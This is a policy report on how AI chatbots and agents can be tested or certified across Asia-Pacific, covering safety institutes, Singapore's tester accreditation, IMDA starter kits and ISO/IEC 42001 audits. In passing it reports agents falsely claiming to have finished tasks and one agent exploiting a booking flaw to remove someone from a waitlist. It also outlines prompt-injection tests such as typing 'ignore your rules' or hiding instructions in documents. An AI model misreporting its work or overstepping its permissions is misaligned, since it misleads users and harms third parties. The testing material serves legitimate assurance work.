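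Testers also need computers, and they need more of them as models become agents. If a chatbot only answers questions, testers can send it a list of prompts and mark the answers. Kim explains that to test whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, the institute has to watch it search for a weakness, enter a system and reach its goal, and then repeat the test. Korea's institute has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and rents two of the servers from a private cloud company. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test models with trillions of parameters, or models with their safeguards removed. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

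### Agreements with developers

An institute can test a released model much as any customer would. It needs the developer's cooperation to get access before release, so the institutes sign memorandums of understanding with developers.

Korea signed three agreements with AI developers in 2026, ZDNet Korea reported in June. The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April, and the two are discussing safety frameworks and testing methods. Korea's AI safety institute signed with OpenAI on 17 June. They agreed to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk areas, and to use the institute's Korean data in joint tests of safety and of how often models make things up. The next day, the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers red teaming of AI agents, tests of safety and misuse in Korean, and faster sharing of information about cyber threats.

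Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Australia's institute says it has memorandums with frontier laboratories and works with them on safety and security.

These agreements are useful, but their published terms mostly cover methods and information. In the November interview, five months after the last Korean agreement, Kim still named access to models as the main unsolved problem, and put it roughly this way: "Companies don't invite us in just because we want to evaluate them."

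### Confidential material and published results

A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak, and a tester who lets an agent attack a test network risks the agent reaching a real one. Korea's institute has asked the government to pay for a shielded facility, cut off from outside networks, with machines and testing tools that Korean companies could share. The facility is still only a request, so companies can't book time there, and the plan, as Kim describes it, is for domestic firms.

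The bargain with developers also involves publication. Korea's institute published very little in its first year and a half. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the kinds of test but gave no detailed results, so buyers could not learn from it how a model had performed.

The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June 2026, covering a test it ran with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak data. Agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at the task were not always careful with the data, and some agents claimed to have finished a job without running the tool it required. These findings are directly useful to a company whose chatbot looks up customers' orders, but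 the company cannot tell whether its supplier's model was tested, because the report identifies the models only as A, B and C.

Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses, and to withhold a model's name if the company asks. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. But the company with the worst result has the most reason to refuse, so a published score from the institute should count for more than no score.

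### What a company can obtain in Korea

For the chatbot company, Korea's institute is mainly a source of research. It tests foreign models, and a large developer can negotiate an agreement with it, but its stated tasks do not include testing products at a company's request. If it did test the chatbot, the result would not count as approval under the AI Basic Act.

TTA is the body to approach for a certificate. It sets technical standards for the Korean telecommunications industry and tests and certifies products. In August 2026 it began certifying AI for manufacturing (홍, 2026, *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*). TTA developed the scheme as part of a Ministry of SMEs and Startups project to promote the use of manufacturing data.

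For a camera system that spots faulty parts on a production line, TTA's certification is meant to cover the system's whole life, from collecting and cleaning the factory's data, through developing the model, to installing and operating it. A test of the model alone would count how many faults it catches. The wider scope makes sense because a good model will still miss faults if the factory changes the lighting and nobody updates the data. TTA drew its criteria from international standards for data quality (ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024), for the quality and testing of AI systems (ISO/IEC 25059 and TS 42119-2) and for manufacturing systems (ISO 22400 and IEC 62264).

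That scheme does not cover the refund chatbot. TTA also runs a broader AI trust certification, CAT, with a category for AI governance. It awarded the first certificate in that category to the government of Gyeonggi Province on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Today. The province had made its governor ultimately responsible for AI. TTA assessed the province against ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI, so the certificate covers the province as an organisation and not its AI systems.

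Both certificates are voluntary, and neither replaces a company's duties under the AI Basic Act. A certificate matters mainly to Korean customers who know TTA's name. Before promising one to a buyer, a foreign company should ask TTA whether it can apply from abroad, what the fee is and which language the documents must be in.

### What a company can obtain in Japan and Australia

Japan's institute helps companies test their own AI systems. It publishes one guide on what to look for in a safety evaluation and another on red teaming, which includes detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype. Many companies found it hard to turn such guidance into questions and scores, so in September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source testing tool with its data sets. Anyone, including a company in Singapore, can download the tool and adapt it to a particular product. About ten companies then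 joined a task force to say where the tool fell short of their needs.

The chatbot company could run this tool today and show the results to the buyer in Tokyo. The institute does not sign such first-party results, and they would have no legal effect. They would still give the buyer more information than a sales brochure, especially if the company shared the questions and settings so that the buyer could repeat the test.

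Japan's institute plans to develop the ability to carry out evaluations itself, and its growing budget and staff suggest that the government intends to follow through.

Australia's institute became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. It analyses and tests new models and applications, helps regulators respond to harm, and takes part in international work on AI safety. Companies get its findings indirectly, through free practical guidance from the National AI Centre. The airline that asked the chatbot company for proof cannot send that company to the institute for a certificate.

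| Body | What a company can obtain today | Open to foreign companies? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Published research; agreements with large developers | Yes, for large developers by agreement | None; it does not approve or block releases |
| TTA | Certificates for manufacturing AI and AI governance | Confirm with TTA | None required by the AI Basic Act |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Guides and a free testing tool | Yes | None |
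| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Guidance through the National AI Centre | Yes | None |

### Singapore, India, Taiwan and China

Singapore's institute also focuses on research and methods, such as its advice on testing whole applications and the agent study with Korea. It helped lead a joint exercise with institutes from several other countries on testing models in different languages. Singapore has turned to private firms for commercial tests and now approves some of these firms.

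India's institute works through a network of universities and research organisations. The country's AI guidelines are voluntary, so they create no legal duty that a result from the institute could satisfy.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened its AI Evaluation Center in December 2023, two years before the legislature passed the AI Basic Act. The Act does not require testing at the centre, but companies selling to Taiwanese banks or hospitals should check whether the forthcoming sector rules refer to it.

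In China, an outside laboratory's work can be used directly in the legal procedure for filing public chatbots, though the internet regulator still makes the decision. China's state-linked bodies include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

### Too few testers

The most obvious objection to public testing is that the institutes are too small. Korea's list of 42 models over 16 months averages about one every 12 days. That is a fair pace for a small team, but Korean companies build far more than 42 products on those models, and each product changes whenever its maker updates its instructions or documents.

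Kim agrees that the institute cannot carry out every safety evaluation, and said in November that specialist firms should handle particular fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard. An evaluator who can tell whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals may not be able to judge whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers. Hiring will also be slow. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI reliability company Think for BL, says Korea has public programmes to train people in AI, chips and security but none with a proper curriculum for AI reliability. Park's company trains such people, so it has an interest in the matter, but Lee's figure of six evaluators also suggests that they are scarce.

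The objection is much weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies worldwide build them and an institute with as many staff as Britain's can examine the most important releases. It is a strong objection to the idea that a public institute could check the chatbots of every bank and airline, but hardly any of the institutes' supporters propose that.

### Access that depends on consent

The claim that only a public body can get unreleased models looks weak in Korea. Money Today found that, as of August 2026, the institute had never tested a model before its release and had no legal or institutional channel for receiving one. By November, Kim was citing assessments done before Kakao, a large Korean internet company, and the National Assembly deployed AI. These assessments are progress, but they fall short of a foreign developer providing an unreleased model for testing.

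Even the United States relies largely on cooperation. Five developers take part in pre-release evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, officials and companies discussed a proposal for up to 30 days of access to closed models that pose serious national security risks before their release. The proposal would have excluded models whose weights anyone can download, which a government can do least about after release because nobody can recall the copies.

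The US government has an advantage over South Korea's because most of the companies concerned are American and want to stay on good terms with their own government. A developer that dislikes Korea's terms can delay its launch there a little. Kim hopes to gain access through diplomacy and new rules. The AI Basic Act already requires developers of very large models to send the ministry the results of their own risk work, but reading those results does not amount to testing the models.

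Once a model is released, institutes can do a good deal of testing without the developer's permission. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its ability to help with cyberattacks, for biological risks and for ways around its safeguards. Such a test would help the chatbot company even a month after release, because the company could still change supplier. Lack of access before release matters most to the public when an early warning would have prevented harm.

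### Promoting an industry while judging it

The science ministry that oversees Korea's institute also wants Korean AI companies to succeed. In December 2025 it announced the results of the country's first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which the institute tested with TTA. Kanana scored higher than Mistral 0.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

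The evaluation used Korea's own tools and compared a newer Korean product with two foreign models from 2024, which favoured the Korean product. The institute also withheld the detailed results for most of the other models it had tested. People in the industry suspected that it was reluctant to show how Korean models compared with the leading foreign ones. Those Korean models included some from a government-backed development project for which the institute also carries out the safety evaluations. The scores may still be accurate, but a foreign company has little reason to treat a Korean ranking of Korean and foreign models as neutral.

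Australia may face a milder version of the same problem. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, presented the institute as a way to strengthen public trust, which the government considers essential for a domestic AI industry. He cited survey findings that only 36% of Australians say they trust the technology. Charlton hopes the institute will raise that figure, which could make it awkward for the institute to publish an alarming result about a product that Australians use every day.

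Lee's proposal would give the Korean institute its own budget and control over hiring, which would make it harder for a ministry to punish an unwelcome finding. This would not be enough, because companies could still refuse to let the institute publish. A rule that fixes the choice of models and the publication date before testing starts would do more for the institute's credibility abroad. Some developers would then decline to take part, and the institute would have to test their models after release, like any other customer.

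## The case for approving private testing firms: Singapore's scheme

Public institutes are too small to test every chatbot that banks, airlines and hospitals use. Private firms could do the testing, but a bank that cannot judge a chatbot usually cannot judge a testing firm either. It may hire a firm that asks a few hundred stock questions and writes a polished report, instead of a better firm that charges more to ask harder questions.

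Singapore's solution is for a government-linked body to examine the testing firms and name those that pass. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told a conference in May 2026 that companies that want proper testing naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, said that nobody had clearly defined a qualified testing firm and that the skills were in short supply, Singapore's Economic Development Board reported (EDB, 2026).

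The main advantage of approving private firms is that a small public staff can cover a lot of testing. Many of the tests in a Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours, including the client's time. At 100 hours each, a firm with ten full-time testers could complete roughly 180 a year, and the state would only have to assess the firm once. Firms can also specialise in hospitals or banks, as the director of Korea's institute wants them to. The state does not have to decide how accurate each chatbot must be, because the client and the tester agree on that.

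### From a free toolkit to outside testers

Singapore began with software that companies could use to test their own AI systems. IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit, at Davos in May 2022. The framework is a checklist based on 11 principles of AI governance, and the toolkit produces a report that a company can show its customers. More than 50 companies took an interest in the first version, including IBM, Hitachi and UBS. AI Verify is still free, but a company that runs it on its own system is doing a first-party check.

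In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop the toolkit as open-source software. Teo said that government could not reach its AI goals on its own, and that the private sector could "participate meaningfully", according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI*. The foundation later released Project Moonshot, a free tool for testing large language models and the applications companies build on them.

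The plan began to include outside testers in October 2023, when IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation opened a first sandbox for evaluating generative AI. They wanted each case to include a model developer, a deployer and a third-party tester where possible, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation announce first of its kind Generative AI*.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

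In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with firms that test it. By May, 17 deployers and 16 testers had taken part, about half of them based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The foundation accepted only applications that were in use or about to be, and required an outside firm to test the whole application. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served people outside the organisation.

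The closest match to the refund chatbot was Changi Airport's virtual concierge. Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated many questions they might ask, to find out where the chatbot made things up or refused reasonable requests. PRISM Eval attacked the same chatbot with thousands of prompts in six areas of harmful content. AIDX tested a customer-service chatbot that Fourtitude had built for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, and wrote attacks specific to the country's religious and racial sensitivities. PwC tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients, measuring how often the drafts contained false or contradictory statements and how much they varied for the same input.

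The most instructive test took place at Changi General Hospital, where an application summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up. Besides comparing the application's final output with a doctor's, the testing firm Softserve ran two other checks. It compared the facts the model extracted from each report with expert-confirmed facts, and it ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation followed. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can then tell whether the model misread the report or drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

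Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, ahead of breaches of industry rules and harmful content. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Public benchmarks helped little except with generic risks such as harmful content, because no public test set contains a particular bank's internal policies. Most testers used another language model to mark the answers, and most also had people review the marks. The tests were fairly small, typically a few hundred cases over two to four weeks.

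IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot showed that outside testers could work inside real companies, but not how many serious faults they found or missed. The participants asked for an accreditation framework for testing, among other things. Some stood to gain from it. In a comment published on AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* page, Miguel Fernandes of Resaro suggested accrediting vendors and their methods, and Resaro was later among the first firms approved.

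### What a company gets from the sandbox

The foundation turned the pilot into a standing service, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. If the foundation accepts a company's application, it introduces the company to testers. The company chooses one after commercial talks, and the two have up to three months to run the test and write a case study for publication.

Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and the tester. Other regulators in Singapore may observe unless the participant refuses. Nobody certifies the application. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for their help, but the tester may charge a fee. In 2025, IMDA and the foundation were working on paying part of that fee for some companies, on conditions that would include testing in Singapore.

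The chatbot company could show the case study to the bank. But the study describes the risks, methods and difficulties and leaves out the results, which the bank would still have to ask for.

Admission isn't automatic either, because each application must add something to what IMDA and the foundation already know about testing. An ordinary English-language refund chatbot might not do that, but one that works in four countries has a better chance, judging by the 13 cases in AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). They include a multilingual customer-support chatbot and an internal chatbot at a Thai bank's technology arm, which the testing firm Vulcan tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written with Latin letters.

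### The AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms on 14 October. The programme is for firms that sell the testing of generative AI applications as a service. A company that only sells testing software does not qualify. The criteria that AI Verify Foundation published before the launch cover five matters:

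- **Technical competence.** The foundation compares the specific tests a firm offers with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit.
- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and must commit to business activity in Singapore.
- **Finances.** The firm must be financially sustainable.
- **Operations.** It must be ready to do the work and have the capacity for it.
- **Business scope.** What the firm says it does must match what it can actually do.

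Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and firms renewing it must meet whatever standards the foundation has adopted by then.

The first five approved firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. A company can hire any of them today, and the criteria do not restrict where a client may be based. All five names appear among the testers in the 2025 pilot, though the pilot report does not identify which of PwC's national firms did the work.

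| Firm | Tested in the 2025 pilot | Tested in the sandbox, as presented in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | Fourtitude's customer-service chatbot; a public health assistant; an enterprise search platform | A job-matching tool; an emotional-support chatbot for children and youths; an ST Engineering product |
| Knovel Engineering | A productivity assistant for HTX, a Singapore government agency | An accounting application with AI agents; a voicebot for training medical students; a property company's internal chatbot |
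| PwC | Standard Chartered's email generator; an internal chatbot at the bank UOB | None |
| Resaro | An anti-money-laundering assistant; a confidential application at the drug company MSD | A legal research tool |
| Vulcan | A manufacturer's multilingual knowledge bot | The Thai-English internal chatbot; a retail customer-service chatbot |

Ng said the foundation recognises each firm for specific competencies, so accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. The chatbot company should therefore ask for a firm's documented scope before signing a contract, because a firm that tested a customer-service chatbot last year may be accredited for something else.

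The foundation does not certify any tested system as safe, and it lists risks that its assessments do not cover, some of which matter a good deal for this chatbot. Assessments exclude risks from differences between deployments, so a test of the Singapore version provides little evidence about the version in the Seoul shop. They also exclude risks that emerge later and risks from integration with other companies' systems, and a bank will want to connect the chatbot to its own customer records. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

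It is too early to say whether private firms will test more than a government institute could. The pilot and sandbox together covered 30 applications between February 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 15 days, which is slightly slower than the rate at which Korea's institute tested models. The comparison is harsh on Singapore, since the foundation picked cases to learn from, and nobody publishes how many tests the firms do privately. But five testing firms are few for all the companies in Singapore that use AI, and Ng has encouraged more testers to apply. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had all shown interest by May but were not in the first group, which may only be because they had not yet applied.

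### A regulator's subsidiary as the approving body

The foundation belongs to IMDA, which regulates media and telecommunications in Singapore and also promotes the technology industry's growth. IMDA wrote the guidelines the foundation uses to assess testing firms, and the foundation offers to introduce accredited firms to possible clients. A body that wants the testing industry to thrive has some reason to be lenient about which firms it accredits, much as Korea's science ministry has a reason to want Korean models to score well.

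IMDA has used accreditation to promote companies before. In 2014 it launched Accreditation@IMDA to help promising technology companies based in Singapore win contracts from government and large enterprises, because buyers doubted small firms with no track record. The new programme does not require a firm to be Singaporean, but its condition about business activity in Singapore has more to do with industrial policy than with a firm's ability to test chatbots. A laboratory in Seoul with more expertise in Korean than any of the five firms would have to commit to doing business in Singapore to get on the list.

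The foundation's ties to industry raise a similar question. According to TechNode Global, seven premier members, including IBM, Microsoft and Google, were to guide its strategy when it opened. Some of these companies make the models that other firms' chatbots run on. *AI Verify testing ecosystem*, an outside overview from Tech Jacks Solutions, lists Resaro as a premier member too. If that is right, one of the five accredited firms has a formal role in guiding the body that accredited it. The foundation ought to explain how it keeps members out of decisions about themselves, although Resaro's membership does not show that it is a poor tester.

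A national accreditation body checks for impartiality as well as competence, and its foreign counterparts check its work. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said in May that accreditation would let testers prove both their competence and their independence. The foundation's five published criteria support only the claim about competence. None mentions impartiality or independence, an omission that matters because clients pay the testers.

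The Singapore Accreditation Council, a national body, began accrediting for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). Two firms in Singapore can therefore both call themselves accredited for AI work, even though one audits how companies manage AI and the other tests chatbots. The airline in Australia should ask who accredited the firm and for what, since the foundation's approval does not carry the international backing that the airline may expect from the word "accredited".

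Still, the international standard that the national body would need for judging chatbot testers is unfinished, which is a good reason not to leave the testing to it yet. Britain has the same difficulty. Its roadmap for AI assurance considers accrediting firms through its national body, UKAS, but *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, gives the small number and narrow scope of the standards as the main drawback. Singapore has chosen to begin with its own guidelines and revise them as testing improves.

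The approving body does not have to be part of government. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST, an international non-profit for cybersecurity firms, has opened an accreditation scheme for companies that test the security of generative AI, also arguing that buyers cannot judge these companies. The scheme covers only security, not problems such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, so a buyer worried about both may want a firm approved under both schemes.

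The foundation could answer much of this criticism without waiting for an international standard. It could add impartiality to its criteria, occasionally give accredited firms a chatbot with known faults, and publish how many of the faults they found. Its published terms provide for annual renewal but do not mention such checks.

### Testing the refund chatbot with the starter kit

Suppose the chatbot company hires one of the five firms to test the Singapore bank's version before launch. The firm would probably follow IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models, which has three steps: identify the risks, test for them and assess the results. The kit covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

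**Identifying the risks.** The tester and the company first decide which of the five risks apply. Bias in decisions is a higher priority if the chatbot decides who gets a refund than if it only explains the refund policy. They also set the pass marks before anyone has seen a score. For example, they might agree that 95% of answers about refunds must be correct and that the chatbot must never reveal another customer's details.

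To test whether the chatbot invents answers, the tester writes questions about refunds and a reference answer for each, with help from someone at the bank who knows the policy. Some questions should contain spelling mistakes or leave out the date of purchase, because real customers write that way. The tester also asks about things the chatbot has no documents on, such as mortgage rates, and checks that it says so instead of making up a figure. Finally, the tester checks that the chatbot retrieved the current policy and not last year's.

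**Testing for undesirable content.** The kit's benchmark for Western contexts is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the tester can run it in Moonshot. The tester should also count the harmless questions that the chatbot refuses, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless to the bank's customers.

Public benchmarks do not help much in testing for leaks, because the secrets are specific to the bank. The tester can load made-up customer records, pose as one customer and ask for another's details, first politely and then with a story about a sick relative. The system should still answer a customer who asks about their own order.

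A tester can attack a chatbot's safeguards directly, by typing an instruction such as "ignore your rules", or indirectly, by hiding the instruction in something the chatbot will read, such as a document in its knowledge base. To see how much the input filter contributes, the tester can switch it off and run the same attacks again.

A simple program can check whether the chatbot gave the right number of days for a refund, but not whether it was rude, so testers often use a second language model to mark answers that require judgement. IMDA warns that these models may favour longer answers or change their marks from one run to the next, and wants human experts to check a sample. The tester should also run the questions several times, since the chatbot can answer the same question differently.

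The company compares the scores with the pass marks, fixes what failed and tests again. It has to keep monitoring the system after launch.

Rare faults are the hardest to catch, and the kit understates how many prompts are needed to find them. IMDA says it takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each risk to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, a figure from a Guardrails AI article in the pilot report. But if every reply has an independent 0.01% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 replies is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the tester would miss the fault more than a third of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA gives its figure to show that brute force is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that point. Testers have to work out where rare faults are likely to occur and focus their prompts there.

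The chatbot company can do much of this itself with the kit and Moonshot, which are both free, before it pays an outside firm. That firm can then spend its hours on the difficult attacks.

### When the chatbot can pay the refund

IMDA launched a second starter kit, for testing AI agents, on 14 October 2026, the same day it named the accredited firms. It had consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Singtel. Testers who follow the new kit examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. They check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

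If a customer asks for a $40 refund and the agent pays $40 to the right card, a test that checks only the outcome would pass the agent. But the log might show that the agent opened three other customers' records to find the order, or approved the payment with a permission meant for managers. In a real example Ng gave, an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

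This kind of test depends on detailed logs, and in four of the 17 pilot cases the testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application. The chatbot company should therefore build in logging before it books a test. It should also ask whether the testing firm's accreditation covers agents, because the criteria published before the launch list only the older kit as an example of the guidelines the foundation uses.

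### ST Engineering's planned centre for robots and drones

ST Engineering, a Singapore technology and defence group, has announced a Transparency Centre for 2027. It will check the software, firmware (the software built into a device) and systems of autonomous machines such as humanoid robots, drones and robotaxis. Manufacturers will be able to use the centre to look for weaknesses that their own checks missed. ST Engineering says it can examine finished software without the source code, which would help an operator whose foreign supplier refuses to share it.

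The centre has only been announced, so a robot maker cannot book a test there yet. The plans ST Engineering has described do not include customer-service chatbots.

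## The case for certifying companies against international standards

An airline in Australia may never have heard of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and a certificate from Korea's TTA matters mainly to Korean buyers. A chatbot company selling in four countries could therefore end up paying for a separate check in each if it relies on national schemes. Supporters of international certification would prefer that it pay for one audit, in which an accredited certifier checks the company's AI management against a standard that buyers in all four countries can look up. The company can then show every buyer the same certificate.

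Businesses already use management system certificates widely. The *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) from Global ACI, the organisation that took over international accreditation in January 2026, counts more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, covering over 5.25 million sites. Nearly half were for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. A purchasing department in Seoul or Sydney has probably handled such certificates, and its staff will have little new to learn if the AI certificate comes from the same certifiers on the same yearly cycle.

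ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for AI certifiers, can also be used in different countries. JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026), the Japanese edition, makes no technical changes to it, and DIN (2026) lists a draft European edition.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. At a company that runs a chatbot, the management system would include the rule on who may change the chatbot's instructions, the target for how often it answers refund questions correctly, and the weekly meeting where staff review complaints.

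The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about each risk, assess the systems' effects on people and control how it handles data. It must also audit itself and have its managers review the results. According to the certifier DQS, the standard has ten clauses and four annexes. Annex A is a reference list of controls, which are specific safeguards such as a procedure for reporting incidents. The company records the controls it chooses in a statement of applicability.

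Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own target for how many refund questions its chatbot must answer correctly, and the auditor checks whether the company has a sensible way of setting and meeting that target.

### How a company gets certified

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) reproduces most of the international procedure in its checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Certifiers elsewhere follow the same steps because the checklist's text comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006.

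The company first tells the certifier which part of its business it wants certified, where its offices are, what work it outsources and whether a consultant helped it prepare. The certifier must make sure this scope covers all the significant processes and risks of the AI systems concerned, so the company could not leave out complaints handling because it is badly run. If its offices in four countries all do the same work, the certifier may visit a sample of them. If the Seoul office adapts the chatbot to Korean and the others only sell it, sampling would not be appropriate.

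The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and other documents to learn how the system is meant to work and whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether the company follows its own procedures. If its policy calls for 200 test questions before each release, an auditor might pick three releases and ask for the results. The auditors see only a sample, and their report has to state this.

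If the company does not meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. They describe the fault but may not suggest its cause or a solution. The certifier can accept a plan to correct a minor nonconformity, but the company must correct a major one and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier cannot verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

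A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carries out a full audit in the third year before renewing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covered four named services, so a company that builds its chatbot on any other AWS service could not rely on it.

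Buyers should read a certificate's scope closely. The Danish company Auditdata (2026) has published a certificate that covers its use of AI to develop, run and improve its products, to provide consulting, and to support internal work. A hurried buyer could easily mistake this for approval of an AI product. The certificate also states, as ISO/IEC 42006 requires, that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

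### ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the certifiers

A certifier who has spent a career checking factories may not know what to ask a company that runs a language model. ISO/IEC published 42006 in July 2025 to deal with this. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
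- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the last five years

The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A. It must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that failed.

One year of AI experience is a low bar for judging a company that works only on AI. The requirement for team leaders is also loose until the end of 2027, because they can substitute experience of three information-security audits for the three AI management-system audits they would otherwise need. This is understandable when few people have audited AI, but a buyer can reasonably ask who led the audit.

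Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out clients' internal audits, whatever the service is called. They also cannot outsource the certification audit. Cedars Digital, a Singapore company that makes carbon-accounting software, used Deloitte as its adviser and SGS as its certifier, according to Philippine Times' *Cedars Digital Achieves ISO/ IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). Certifiers still have some reason to be lenient, because their clients pay them.

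Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that certification against ISO 42001 was available about 19 months before ISO 42006, which sets the requirements for certifiers, was final. AISI Japan lists the United States, Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore among the places where accreditation began early. Some of these early certifiers may have worked from a draft of ISO 42006. The bank in Singapore should therefore ask the holder of an early certificate whether the certifier has since audited it under the final rules.

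### How India accredits AI certifiers

NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) is only six pages long because it relies on international standards for nearly everything. A certifier seeking Indian accreditation must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, along with several documents from the international accreditation bodies.

NABCB requires certifiers to define what their staff must know about the technical, legal and regulatory developments that matter to each client. It has decided not to divide accreditation by sector, so the same accreditation covers audits of a hospital's diagnostic software and a shop's chatbot, and the certifier has to show that it chose the right people for each. ISO/IEC 42006 helps a little because it calls for certifiers to define technical areas, either by type of AI, such as language processing, or by use,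 such as fraud detection.

NABCB does not set its own number of audit days. The certifier calculates the time from Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, considering whether the client produces AI, develops or provides it, uses it, or does several of these. The chatbot company has more than one role because it buys a model and sells a product built on it. The certifier can divide the total among its auditors but cannot reduce it, and must add time if it needs to check corrections. An interpreter's hours do not count towards the total, which matters when a team that speaks no Korean audits in Seoul.

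The January 2026 edition is partly out of date. The only change it records is NABCB's new office address, and it still provides for using a draft of 42006 until the final version is published, although that had happened six months earlier. It also cites clause 9.1.5 for audit time, but in the published standard that clause covers site sampling and audit time is in 9.1.4. The old number is probably left over from the draft.

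NABCB's April 2026 checklist uses the published text. The certifier goes through it clause by clause, noting which of its procedures meets each requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark each requirement yes or no and add comments. This stage covers only documents, but certifiers must also get their clients to accept observers, who can include assessors from the accreditation body. Any assessors at the chatbot company's audit would be there to judge the auditors.

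### One certifier, three accreditations

The British certifier BSI shows how a single firm can serve several markets. By November 2025, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ANAB, the North American body, did so in March 2026, and BSI (2026) named China and Japan among the markets where it expects this accreditation to matter.

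A certifier like BSI is convenient for the chatbot company, which can use it for all its offices. But BSI holds accreditations from three bodies, which suggests that not every buyer accepts every accreditation. The regional agreement meant to make one accreditation enough did not yet cover AI management systems in April 2026, according to AISI Japan. None of BSI's three accreditation bodies is in Asia-Pacific. A buyer in Tokyo who prefers a Japanese accreditation can look for a certificate from SGS Japan or TÜV Rheinland Japan, both of which the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC approved in January 2026.

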